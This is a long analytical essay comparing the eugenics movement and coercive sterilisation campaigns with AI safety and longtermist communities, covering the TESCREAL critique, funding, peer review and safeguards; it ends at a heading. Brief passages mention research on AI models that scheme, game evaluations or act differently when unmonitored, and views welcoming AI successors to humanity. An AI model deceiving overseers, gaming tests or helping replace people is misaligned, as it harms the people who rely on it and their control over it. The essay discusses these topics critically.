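Ranking is a weaker explanation of the Indian campaign. On paper, the campaign applied equally to a judge and a porter who each had three children. In practice, the police took the porter to be sterilised, so officials evidently gave poor people's wishes less weight, but they did not start from a theory that the poor had worse genes. Robert Graham openly ranked sperm donors but sterilised nobody. Ranking helps to explain who suffers once a state has decided to use force, but it does not reliably lead to force.

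### Experts and patrons who answered to nobody they affected

Morgan argues that campaigners and experts in American eugenics worked together to dismiss valid criticism. He doesn't think the movement rested on pseudoscience or on a mistaken scientific consensus. The Carnegie Institution's conduct fits his account well, since it kept the Eugenics Record Office open for more than four years after its own reviewers had rejected the office's records in 1935.

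Sir Bernard Mallet, president of the British Eugenics Society, wrote to Fisher asking for a pamphlet on sterilisation that would be "technical and rather difficult to understand", perhaps with a formula or two. Mallet wanted to impress doctors by showing them that the genetics was more complicated than they assumed, though some of them knew the patients much better than Fisher did.

India provides the clearest evidence that accountability matters. Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977, voters removed her from office, and the compulsory sterilization campaign ended. American attitudes to eugenics changed more slowly. Paul links that change to the civil rights, women's and patients' rights movements, which gave more of the people at risk a voice.

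Sweden is a harder case. It had free elections, a free press and a critical ombudsman, yet for years parliament did nothing. Swedish politicians answered to the voters, most of whom never expected to be sterilised.

Someone who blames unaccountable experts can correctly reply that the patients had no say. But people compelled by a state have almost never had the power to stop it, so this reply adds little to the fact that they were compelled. A more useful test is what happened when patients or their defenders got a hearing. In Sweden, sterilisations in institutions fell sharply in the early 1950s, after the ombudsman's report and a newspaper scandal.

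### Stakes large enough to justify harm

Alexander's Adraste argues that if eugenics would bring only small benefits, there is little reason to bother with it, but if the benefits would be enormous, its supporters will give in to the temptation to go beyond sperm banks and free contraception when these prove too slow.

In a footnote, another character, Coria, defends Ehrlich on the grounds that he sincerely expected a catastrophe and put his case to governments, which is how a society is supposed to decide such things. If Ehrlich had been right, Coria argues, mass sterilisation might have saved the world. Coria concludes that Ehrlich was stupid but not evil, and that anyone who wants to do better must be smarter, not more moral. Alexander rejects this conclusion but admits he finds it hard to say where it goes wrong, because governments do override people's rights in emergencies.

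A calculation of expected benefits can seem to justify great harm when its estimates are wrong. Suppose a planner in 1975 sees a 10 per cent chance of a famine that will kill 300 million people, and believes that forcibly sterilising eight million people would prevent it. On those estimates, the campaign saves 30 million lives on average. If a forced sterilisation is a quarter as bad as a death, the harm is equivalent to two million deaths, and the campaign seems well justified. But if the chance of famine is really 1 per cent and the campaign would prevent only a twentieth of the deaths, it saves 150,000 lives on average and does the same harm. Nobody knew which estimates were closer to the truth, but the campaign was certain to involve eight million forced sterilisations.

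The same country provides a counterexample. In the early 1970s, health workers in India sometimes vaccinated people against smallpox by force, as the historian Paul Greenough has documented. They also had foreign backing and believed the stakes were very high. India recorded its last case in 1975. One can still object to their methods, but the vaccine worked and protected the person who received it. Oliver Wendell Holmes missed that difference when he compared Buck's sterilization to vaccination.

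A belief in very large stakes was neither necessary for harm nor enough to cause it. Many of the people who carried out sterilisations, including Swedish and American officials, wanted to free beds and save money and were not thinking about the fate of humanity. Hermann Muller believed that the future of the species depended on its genes, but he rejected compulsion. Belief in very large stakes did, however, make opposition seem irresponsible.

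### Would rationalists have resisted?

In *Avoiding Moral Fads?*, an essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, Davis Kingsley doubts that rationalists or effective altruists would have fallen for the Nazis, but worries that they would have accepted eugenics because so many scientists and doctors did. The worry is reasonable, because a careful reader who checked the best authorities would have found that they supported eugenics. According to *The Eugenics Movement*, the genetics textbooks of the period promoted it, and the journal *Science* printed a favourable review of Madison Grant's racist book *The Passing of the Great Race*.

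One forum member replied that most effective altruists would very probably have supported some kind of eugenics, though perhaps not killing. Another suggested following firm rules, such as never operating on people without their consent, even when a calculation favours breaking those rules. The consent rule would have protected Buck, but it would have protected Swedish patients less because they often signed a form.

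Kingsley's two other examples, lobotomy and recovered-memory therapy, are useful because they don't involve eugenics. Surgeons lobotomised tens of thousands of people, and the operation's inventor won a Nobel Prize. In the 1980s and 1990s, therapists who believed they were recovering buried memories of abuse produced false ones, and some innocent people went to prison. Both practices depended on confident professionals with weak evidence, and on patients or defendants who found it hard to contradict them, rather than on ranking people by heredity or trying to save civilisation.

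### How the cases compare

The rates in this table are rough averages over each programme, and they include operations that people freely chose:

| Case | Compulsion | Ranking by heredity | Who could resist | What supporters feared | Sterilisations a year per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | By law | Yes | Courts, which mostly approved after 1927 | National decline, cost of institutions | Under 1 |
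| Sweden | Compulsion or pressure in 43% of cases | Partly | Voters, press, ombudsman | Falling birth rate, cost of welfare | About 20 |
| Britain | Detention, but no sterilisation law | Yes | Labour MPs and Catholics | National decline | Very few |
| Nazi Germany | By law, followed by killing | Yes | Almost nobody safely | Decline of the race | About 50 |
| India, 1975–1977 | Quotas, penalties and force | No | Almost nobody until the election | Famine | More than 600 |

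In all five countries, officials relied on weak evidence and used their power on people who had little say and whose wishes they discounted. The weak evidence ranged from careless pedigrees in America to failed forecasts in India. The eugenic programmes all ranked people by heredity, but the Indian programme, which was the fastest of all, did not.

Only Germany and India combined a sense of national emergency with a government that had silenced its opponents. That combination seems especially dangerous, but we cannot tell from these cases which factor did more damage, because both countries had both. We also cannot fully separate compulsion from unaccountable power, because a state can seldom compel people who are able to stop it.

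Paul warns that the eugenic cases are also few and not independent. German eugenicists learned from Americans, who had learned from the British, so the five countries provide much less evidence than five independent cases would. Historians also chose these cases because people had suffered. Studying confident, well-funded movements that feared a catastrophe and harmed nobody would better distinguish between the explanations than studying a sixth sterilisation programme.

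## How far AI safety and longtermist communities resemble the eugenics movement

Like the eugenics movement, AI safety is a confident movement with rich backers that fears a catastrophe. It is too early to know whether it will do more good than harm. Its harshest critics think the resemblance goes much further. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the fullest case for this in a paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. People still rely on that paper; *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-black racism and AI, cites it when explaining the AI safety community's "deep ties to eugenics".

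### The TESCREAL argument

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to cause a sudden break in history, and cosmists hope that humans and AIs will spread through the universe and remake it. Gebru and Torres mainly want to explain why companies are trying to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, describes an argument with roughly these steps:

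1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies are closely tied to it.
2. The same people, including several billionaires, belong to more than one of these communities, and their money and ideas drive the race to build AGI.
3. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes are still common in these communities, along with their preoccupation with IQ.
4. Believers expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, and beside these the harm that AI does now looks small.
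5. The race to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic tradition, and talk of "safety" helps companies escape responsibility for the harm.

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and faded in the 1970s, and the second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to change people within one generation. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, claims that racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI because of its eugenic roots.

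The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. If a system is supposed to do everything, nobody can list all its uses, so nobody can design proper tests for it. Gebru and Torres would prefer AI with a defined purpose, such as diagnosing a particular disease. General-purpose systems have become far more capable since 2024, which makes AGI harder to dismiss as a fantasy, but testers can still check only a sample of the ways people might use them.

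The fourth step draws on longtermist arithmetic. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that about 10³⁸ people per century could live in the cluster of galaxies around our own if planet-sized computers ran simulated minds. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁰ would then be worth 10⁸, or 100 million, lives in a single century, and almost any harm today could seem justified. Torres separates a moderate longtermism, which makes the far future a key priority, from a radical one, which makes it the top priority. The arithmetic is much more dangerous when combined with the radical version. The philosopher William MacAskill defended the moderate version in his book on the subject, but told a reporter that the radical one was "probably right".

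### From improving humans to replacing them

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) extends the accusation to people who would like machines to succeed the human species, either by copying human minds onto computers or by building separate AIs to take over. Torres argues that a copied mind would not be the person it came from, which would mean that uploading everyone would kill everyone. A computer could run two copies of a mind, and if both were the original person, deleting one would make that person both alive and dead.

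Torres quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier as evidence that people want the other kind of replacement. Lanier says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people. In June 2025 the market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Lanier's impression doesn't establish how common this view is, and guests at the symposium may disagree with its title, but some people plainly do hold the view.

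Most people in AI safety are trying to keep humans alive and in control, and the replacement of humanity by machines is close to the outcome they fear most. Longtermists are harder to place, because anyone who counts simulated minds among the 10³⁸ future people has some reason to welcome digital successors, provided that those successors are conscious and live well.

"Eugenics" is a loose word for all this, since nobody would be influencing births or heredity. But it shares with eugenics the idea that a small group may decide what kind of being should inherit the future. J. D. Bernal, who imagined scientists leaving the rest of humanity behind in a "human zoo", is a closer precursor than Galton.

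### Brennan, Hughes and the word "conspiracy"

Ozy Brennan replied to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism. Brennan objects that the label treats people who disagree with each other as followers of one ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. The page *TESCREAL* on Kris Yotam's wiki quotes Oliver Habryka making the same complaint: "I've never in my life met a cosmist".

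Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions. Both think human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, and humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Using the acronym to name such shared assumptions can help outsiders follow an argument whose premises nobody has explained.

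Most of Brennan's criticism concerns Torres's articles for general readers. The 2024 paper is more careful. It acknowledges that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, and claims only that the ideologies drive the race. But even the paper treats hopes of paradise and fears of extinction as two parts of the same outlook. That grouping makes sense in a history of ideas, but it is much less helpful to a legislator, who needs to know whether someone wants AGI built or stopped.

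Brennan answers the objection about arithmetic by saying that philosophers generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, not as advice. People who fear AI mostly think the danger is large and near. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone expects 400 million deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, and can find that alarming without counting simulated minds. This is a good answer to the charge that AI safety depends on science-fiction numbers. But it does not remove the danger that people will use high stakes to excuse harm, because Paul Ehrlich also thought the famine he predicted was likely and near.

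Brennan also accuses Torres of utopianism, because Torres has called for an end to economic growth and perhaps to all technological innovation, which would harm many disabled people who depend on technology. Torres may have overstated the case, but even if Torres's utopia is worse than other people's, that does not justify theirs.

James Hughes, who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, and the researcher Eli Sennesh published a different reply in June 2023. They called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles and ignores each one's progressive wing. They made the same case on the podcast Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Their point about progressives is fair, since socialists as well as libertarians have been transhumanists. The label "conspiracy theory" is mostly unfair, because a conspiracy needs secrecy, and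 Gebru and Torres rely on books, published grants and old public email lists. The same few people did found or lead several of these movements. But critics who draw such networks risk treating every connection as agreement, as conspiracy theories can.

### How much descends from eugenics

The evidence for descent from eugenics is strongest for transhumanism, which took its name and some of its ideas from Julian Huxley and his circle. Bostrom begins his history of transhumanism much earlier, with a desire for new capacities that is "as ancient as our species itself". That is true but too general to explain a particular movement. *Cosmos-politanism*, a scholarly history of transhumanist ideas about world order, starts with the First World War and describes how these ideas gained scientific authority and "their modern transhumanist form". Gebru and Torres's claim of descent is well supported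 for transhumanism, although Huxley's contemporaries included people like Bernal, who had little interest in breeding.

Effective altruism has a different origin even in Torres's account. The Truthdig primer traces it to a 1972 article on famine, in which Peter Singer asked why a child starving far away should matter less than one drowning in a nearby pond, and then to a search for the charities that save the most lives. Longtermism combined these ideas with Bostrom's estimates of the future population, so only one of its two sources leads back to transhumanism. Philosophers had also argued much earlier that future people matter as much as present ones. Henry Sidgwick did so in Victorian England, on utilitarian grounds unrelated to heredity.

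The fear of machines also has its own history, including early warnings that did not rely on eugenics. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that warned of a catastrophe in which machines dominate people.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety as a research programme to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, both of whom were active Extropians in the 1990s. Although the field's central fear came from computing, some of the people who built the field came to it through transhumanism.

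Torres makes the bolder claim, in an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. DeepMind's history gives this some support. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were involved in these circles before they started the company, when AGI was an unfashionable goal. But the claim goes too far if it is about the idea of AGI itself, because the scientists who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s already hoped to make machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

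Even a complete history of how these ideas descend from eugenics would not settle whether they are true. Galton and Pearson developed correlation partly to support eugenics, and critics of eugenics have used it ever since. Defenders of AI safety can also make the mistake of judging ideas by their origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' language to twentieth-century Christian arguments about the millennium, which has no bearing on whether the critics are right.

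Intellectual ancestry can suggest where to look for unexamined assumptions. A natural candidate is the idea that intelligence is a single scale. Both Bostrom and Yudkowsky have used a diagram that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee and the "village idiot" to Einstein. A eugenicist could have drawn the same diagram, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it to argue that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point compared with what a machine might reach, which makes differences between people look trivial. The scale may well be too simple for AI, since a system can be brilliant at one task and poor at another, but here it supports nearly the opposite of the eugenicists' conclusion.

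### What the associations show

There is evidence associating these communities with eugenics, but it is uneven. It includes Bostrom's email, the guest lists at Manifest, and essays on LessWrong that propose genetic enhancement as an answer to AI risk.

Globaia's digest of the 2024 paper describes a less familiar example, a measure tested by the Centre for Effective Altruism that scored people partly by IQ. It was called PELTIV, or "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a person with an IQ of 100 would lose points and that only people above 120 could earn them. About 91 per cent of the population falls below 120. People who worked on AI scored highest, and those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low.

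The Centre tried to express people's value to the long-term future as a number and included IQ in the formula. This is uncomfortably close to what Galton wanted to do, even though the Centre was not deciding who should have children. An organisation with limited staff does have to decide whom to spend time on, and universities also select for ability.

None of this shows how common such attitudes are. Gebru and Torres call them pervasive, but their evidence is quotations from prominent people, and one could collect damaging quotations from almost any movement of this size. But leaders matter more than ordinary members because they choose whom to hire and what to fund. A careful reader could conclude that leading figures have been too tolerant of these views without believing that most AI safety researchers share them.

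### Who pays for the field

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how dependent the field is on a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". Effective altruists provide only a small part of global health spending, but they dominate the funding of AI safety, partly because they took it up so early. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so it was funding criticism of its own influence.

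The connections are personal as well as financial. METR, a charity that tests advanced AI models, began inside an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith. But a researcher who falls out with one funder may have few others to ask for money.

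American eugenics also depended on rich patrons, and the Carnegie Institution was slow to act on what its own advisers told it. But concentrated funding does not always end badly. The charity now called the March of Dimes paid for much of America's polio research in the 1940s and 1950s. When it had a vaccine to test, it ran a trial involving more than a million children and paid a separate team at the University of Michigan to judge the results, so that people outside the charity could say if it was wrong.

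AI safety also gets money from outside this circle, from governments and AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI have both run grant programmes for alignment research. Company money makes the field less dependent on effective altruists, but it increases the field's reliance on the businesses whose AI it is supposed to make safe.

### Who belongs to it

The size and makeup of the AI safety field depend on how it is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. That would include people who study racial bias in hiring software, many of whom dislike the AI safety community. If the field means only those who attend the same events, read the same forums and apply to the same funders, it is much smaller and more uniform. Critics usually mean this smaller group, as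 does Transformer when it describes "a small, homogeneous community".

The field's homogeneity is clearest in where people live and what they study. It is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many researchers work, live and go out with one another. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) adds that cost favours technical methods, since a paper based on computer experiments can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Training fellowships also favour technical methods. The field could become very good at examining models while learning little about the people those models affect.

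The communities' membership is also changing. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Newcomers may bring other views, but they may also adopt their mentors' views because they need a mentor's approval to get a job.

### How ideas gain acceptance

The main academic study of these habits is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in 2024 in the same issue of *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a campus reading group, take career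 advice from an effective altruist charity, get a job at an AI company and read the forums in the evenings, all within one network.

Ahmed told Hendrix that not everyone joins out of conviction. Some computer science professors took grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund, which gave them time away from teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the fund. Others told Ahmed they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community. This might be how ideological capture looks to the people involved, but it could also be how most people join most movements, and a professor who takes a grant has not necessarily adopted the funder's ideas.

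Someone posted the study's abstract on LessWrong, one of the forums it discusses. The post drew three comments, which were about how hard the abstract was to read and who had written it. One thread is weak evidence of how people received the study. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) later credited Ahmed and colleagues with identifying a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk of monoculture, and proposed a code of research practice in response.

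Forecasting shows why monoculture matters. Suppose n forecasters are equally good, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The average of their forecasts is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Agreement among twenty forecasters looks just as impressive when their errors are strongly correlated as when they are weakly correlated. If the correlation (ρ) is 0.1, the twenty provide about as much evidence as seven independent forecasters. That falls to fewer than two if ρ is 0.5 because they all read the same essays and talk to the same friends.

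Many AI safety researchers avoid the usual academic checks. Some think AGI is too close to wait even the three months a fast conference takes, and computer science reviewing is often poor anyway. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Specialists in language processing complain that some AI safety researchers reinvent methods published years ago.

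Weak peer review in AI safety and longtermist communities is closer to a difference from eugenics than a resemblance. Eugenicists had university chairs, journals and textbooks, and the approval of other scientists made their errors harder to challenge. A better parallel is that the same small circle collected, interpreted and vouched for the evidence, as at Cold Spring Harbor.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2025 about experiments on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals of their own. They compared this work to research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped chimpanzees could talk read too much into the animals' gestures. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they observed that a small set of overlapping authors, who already thought AGI was near, wrote most of the papers. Summerfield and his colleagues wanted better evidence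 because they took the risk seriously.

The critics have a similar weakness. Like AI safety researchers, they thought the normal review system was unfair to them and set up a friendlier one. Jenna Burrell, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Some had struggled to publish elsewhere, where reviewers had told them they were too negative or generalised too much.

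### Influence on companies and laws

AI safety ideas have clearly influenced the leading AI companies. Several publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and set out what they will do if they find them. *Whose Safety?* objects that companies design these frameworks internally rather than through democratic deliberation. The objection is sound, but the alternative at the time was probably no published framework at all, and it is easier to hold a company to promises it has written down.

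Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist charities spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress. American scientific societies have run similar programs for decades, so the method is ordinary, but few other causes can afford it on this scale. Private donors also paid for the expert advice that the eugenicist Harry Laughlin gave Congress.

California's bill SB 1047 shows the limits of this influence. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophe, and one of its sponsors was an arm of the Center for AI Safety. Technology companies, investors and many academics publicly opposed it. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The developers it would have regulated had lawyers, lobbyists and access to the governor, so they could defend their interests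 much better than Carrie Buck, whose own lawyer supported her sterilization.

| Feature | Eugenics movement | AI safety and longtermism | How alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | A few rich patrons, and later the state | A few donors, plus AI companies and governments | Close |
| Academic standing | Chairs, textbooks and leading journals | Long on the fringe, now increasingly accepted | Different |
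| Who judged the evidence | Often the people who had collected it | Often colleagues and friends | Fairly close |
| Access to lawmakers | Appointed experts and model laws | Fellowships, government posts and sponsored bills | Fairly close |
| Ranking people by ability | The basis of the programme | Present in some groups, but not needed for the argument about AI | Partly alike |
| The feared disaster | National or racial decline over generations | Catastrophe within decades or sooner | Both enormous, but AI more urgent |
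| Whom the measures restrict | Mostly poor and disabled people | Mostly large AI developers | Very different |
| Testing the claims | Slow, with heredity and upbringing mixed together | Fast for present systems, impossible for the final disaster | Partly different |
| Critics inside the movement | Some, often in private | Many, often in public | Different, with exceptions |

### Where the differences are only partial

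The most important difference is whom the measures restrict, because every eugenic programme that did great harm used power against people who could not resist it. Asking a company worth billions to test its product does not do that. But some proposals would go much further. Yudkowsky has supported a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that build forbidden AI, even if they have nuclear weapons. Brennan replies that governments already accept some risk of nuclear war in other disputes, which is true but not very reassuring. Delaying AI would also harm people who had no part in the decision, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might have helped to find.

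Not everyone in AI safety works on restraint. Many work for AI developers, and their research makes AI systems more useful and therefore easier to sell. Gebru and Torres say that companies use talk of existential risk to present themselves as humanity's guardians. Transformer, a publication that shares many of the field's concerns, makes nearly the same charge and calls the practice "safety-washing". A few people in these communities also want to change which children are born because of AI.

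Researchers can test many of the field's claims on existing systems, such as whether a model scores well without doing its task or behaves differently when there are signs that it is not being monitored. They can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions, whereas Charles Davenport could not raise the same child in two different homes to separate heredity from upbringing. This is a large advantage, but outsiders often cannot examine the most advanced models closely, and an experiment that is easy to repeat can still be hard to interpret, as the dispute about scheming shows. Researchers also cannot run experiments on human extinction, and they still have to rely on argument to infer from today's systems what a much more powerful one would do. A close-knit community is most likely to go wrong in making that inference.

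AI safety also has many critics within the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, asked interviewees what big mistakes their community had made and told them not to defer to others' opinions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one popular research method "misguided" and blamed it partly on grantmakers. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that many established academics think the site's users know little and are far too sure of themselves. T. H. Morgan, by contrast, kept his objections to Davenport's work private for ten years.

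Criticising an employer is harder than criticising a forum. A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything that might look bad, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish.

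## Safeguards for AI safety and longtermist communities

Researchers outside the AI companies also worry about offending the people who pay them. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a long criticism of the field's outlook, with proposals for reform. Both institutes depended heavily on rich donors who shared that outlook.

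### Cremer and Kemp, and what followed

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, describe a "techno-utopian approach" that dominates the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that the far future should often take priority over the present. They argue that few people hold this view, and that such a small group should not decide which risks everyone else runs. They do not try to prove the view false.

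Cremer and Kemp also fear that a government expecting extinction would claim emergency powers. Their main example is a paper by Nick Bostrom about a world where a new technology makes mass destruction easy. Bostrom imagines that everyone might have to wear a tag with cameras and microphones so that the police could intervene early. Cremer and Kemp accept that some readers will take this as speculation, but point out that Bostrom listed worldwide surveillance under "policy implications". They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve such policies first, because those citizens would bear the risk.

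In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they thought donors would take offence. The donors' representatives replied that the donors would not be offended. William MacAskill offered to fund more criticism, and a commenter wrote that whoever had predicted a bad reaction "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The scholars may have been acting on a threat that never existed. Other readers found the paper too broad and poorly argued, and one complained that it ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a vote.

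Cremer then sent funders a draft list of changes, *EA Structural Reforms*. She asked for whistleblower protection, collective decisions about grants, and reports on conflicts of interest. She also wanted each organisation to halve its reliance on effective altruist donors within five years. In February 2022 she took similar proposals to MacAskill. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Cremer wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that she had failed to get any of her suggestions adopted.

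The collapse of FTX led to more reform than the paper had. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) report spending about two person-months interviewing about 20 people, reading nearly all the forum's recent posts on reform, and doing other work on the project. They found few clearly worthwhile changes, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a change would help or do harm.

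Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and about a dozen other projects, did much more. Its American chief executive, Robinson (2024), writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that every member of its British and American boards left after the collapse. Effective Ventures hired lawyers, began checking large donors' backgrounds and improved its whistleblowing rules. It then decided to close and let its projects become independent. These changes should make misconduct easier to catch, but they don't give outsiders the say that Cremer and Kemp mainly wanted them to have.

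Most of the safeguards that the history of eugenics suggests exist only in part:

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | In AI safety now |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on harming people | Forced sterilisation in Virginia and India | Ordinary law and university ethics boards, but no shared rule |
| A say for those affected | Patients whose wishes officials ignored | Occasional public consultations |
| Several funders and outside review | The Carnegie Institution's long delay | Some government and company money, little regular review |
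| Protected and paid critics | Geneticists who objected in private | Legal protection at large AI developers, occasional prizes and grants |
| Research kept apart from campaigning | Davenport and Laughlin doing both | Varies by organisation |
| Rules on guests and affiliations | Prestigious names that lent eugenics authority | Each organisation decides for itself |
| Reversible decisions | Operations and laws that outlasted their evidence | Research on correctable AI, but no general rule |

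### Limits that no calculation can override

A fixed limit rules out certain acts, such as operating on people without their consent, whatever benefit anyone expects. Even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to want one. Suppose officials consider 100 proposals to harm a few people for the good of many. Only five are justified, and the officials have a 90% chance of judging each one correctly. They will approve four or five of the justified proposals and nine or ten of the unjustified ones, so about two-thirds of their approvals will be wrong. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill similarly says that naive calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never correct in practice.

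American medical researchers accepted firmer limits after a scandal. In 1972 a journalist revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress created a commission, which set out the principles in its 1979 Belmont Report that researchers should respect people's choices, weigh the risks to them against the benefits, and distribute the burdens of research fairly. Ethics boards now review most federally funded research on people and can reject it.

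These rules would not have helped Carrie Buck, because Virginia was not doing research on her. Under the rules, boards are also supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, including effects on public policy. A board could therefore approve a study of genes and intelligence without considering how the results might be used.

The US federal government wrote separate rules for sterilisation in 1978. It pays only if the patient is at least 21 and, in most cases, has waited 30 days after consenting. It does not pay for sterilising people confined in institutions, and doctors may not take consent from a woman who is seeking an abortion. Such rules would have prohibited much of what Swedish officials did, but somebody has to enforce them. State auditors found that 144 women in California's prisons had their tubes tied between 2005 and 2013, and that staff had not obtained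 consent properly in 39 of those cases.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. The 30-day wait prevents some poor women from having an operation they want straight after giving birth, while women with private insurance don't have to wait. Ethics review causes similar problems. In 2007 a federal office decided that researchers should have had fuller ethics approval to study a checklist that had sharply cut infections in Michigan hospitals. The researchers had to stop collecting data until the office changed its position.

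No comparable rule covers AI safety and longtermist communities as a whole. A useful rule would have to name particular acts, such as violence, forced medical treatment or pressure on people's decisions about having children. A ban on all harm would forbid nearly everything, since even delaying AI would harm somebody. A narrow list would sometimes be wrong too, since a ban on forced medical treatment would have stopped the smallpox vaccinators in India.

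### A say for the people affected

British Catholics and trade unionists had MPs who voted against the sterilisation bill in 1931, but patients facing sterilisation had almost no voice in any country. Cremer and Kemp expect democracy to prevent extreme measures because voters will not tolerate a catastrophe that could kill them. They cite evidence that democracies avoid famines and that diverse groups often solve problems better than groups of similar experts do.

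That argument works well for extinction, which threatens everyone, but not for a policy like Sweden's, which threatened only a minority. Such a minority needs its own representatives as well as a vote. The United Nations convention on disability, adopted in 2006, requires governments to consult disabled people through their own organisations.

AI safety has barely begun to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 30 civil-society organisations among its reviewers, but none appears from its name to represent disabled people. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. The principles they supported included making its answers accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results but was not obliged to use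 them in its products.

Some calls for inclusion are about which research concerns the field welcomes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that presenting AI safety as a project about existential risk drives away researchers who have other concerns. Its review of 383 papers found that the most common subject was how AI systems handle noisy or unusual data, and that only a few papers discussed human extinction.

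Their method partly explains the result. They searched academic databases for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", which brought in a lot of ordinary engineering, and they left out forums such as LessWrong. They show that much safety research happens outside the community its critics describe, but they don't show that the community itself is broad. Bringing in more engineers might correct some technical mistakes, but it would not give any power to someone rejected for a job by an AI system.

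Participation can also be slow, and people who don't represent those affected can take it over. France's climate assembly brought together 150 citizens over about nine months, and the government then dropped or weakened many of their proposals. Parents founded the American charity Autism Speaks in 2005 and largely spoke for it. Many autistic adults disagreed with its aims, and it appointed its first autistic board members only in 2015. An AI organisation that wants advice from disabled people should let disabled people's organisations choose the representatives, pay them for their time, and answer their objections in writing. That would still leave out future generations and some people with severe intellectual disabilities, for whom somebody else has to speak.

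### Several funders and regular outside review

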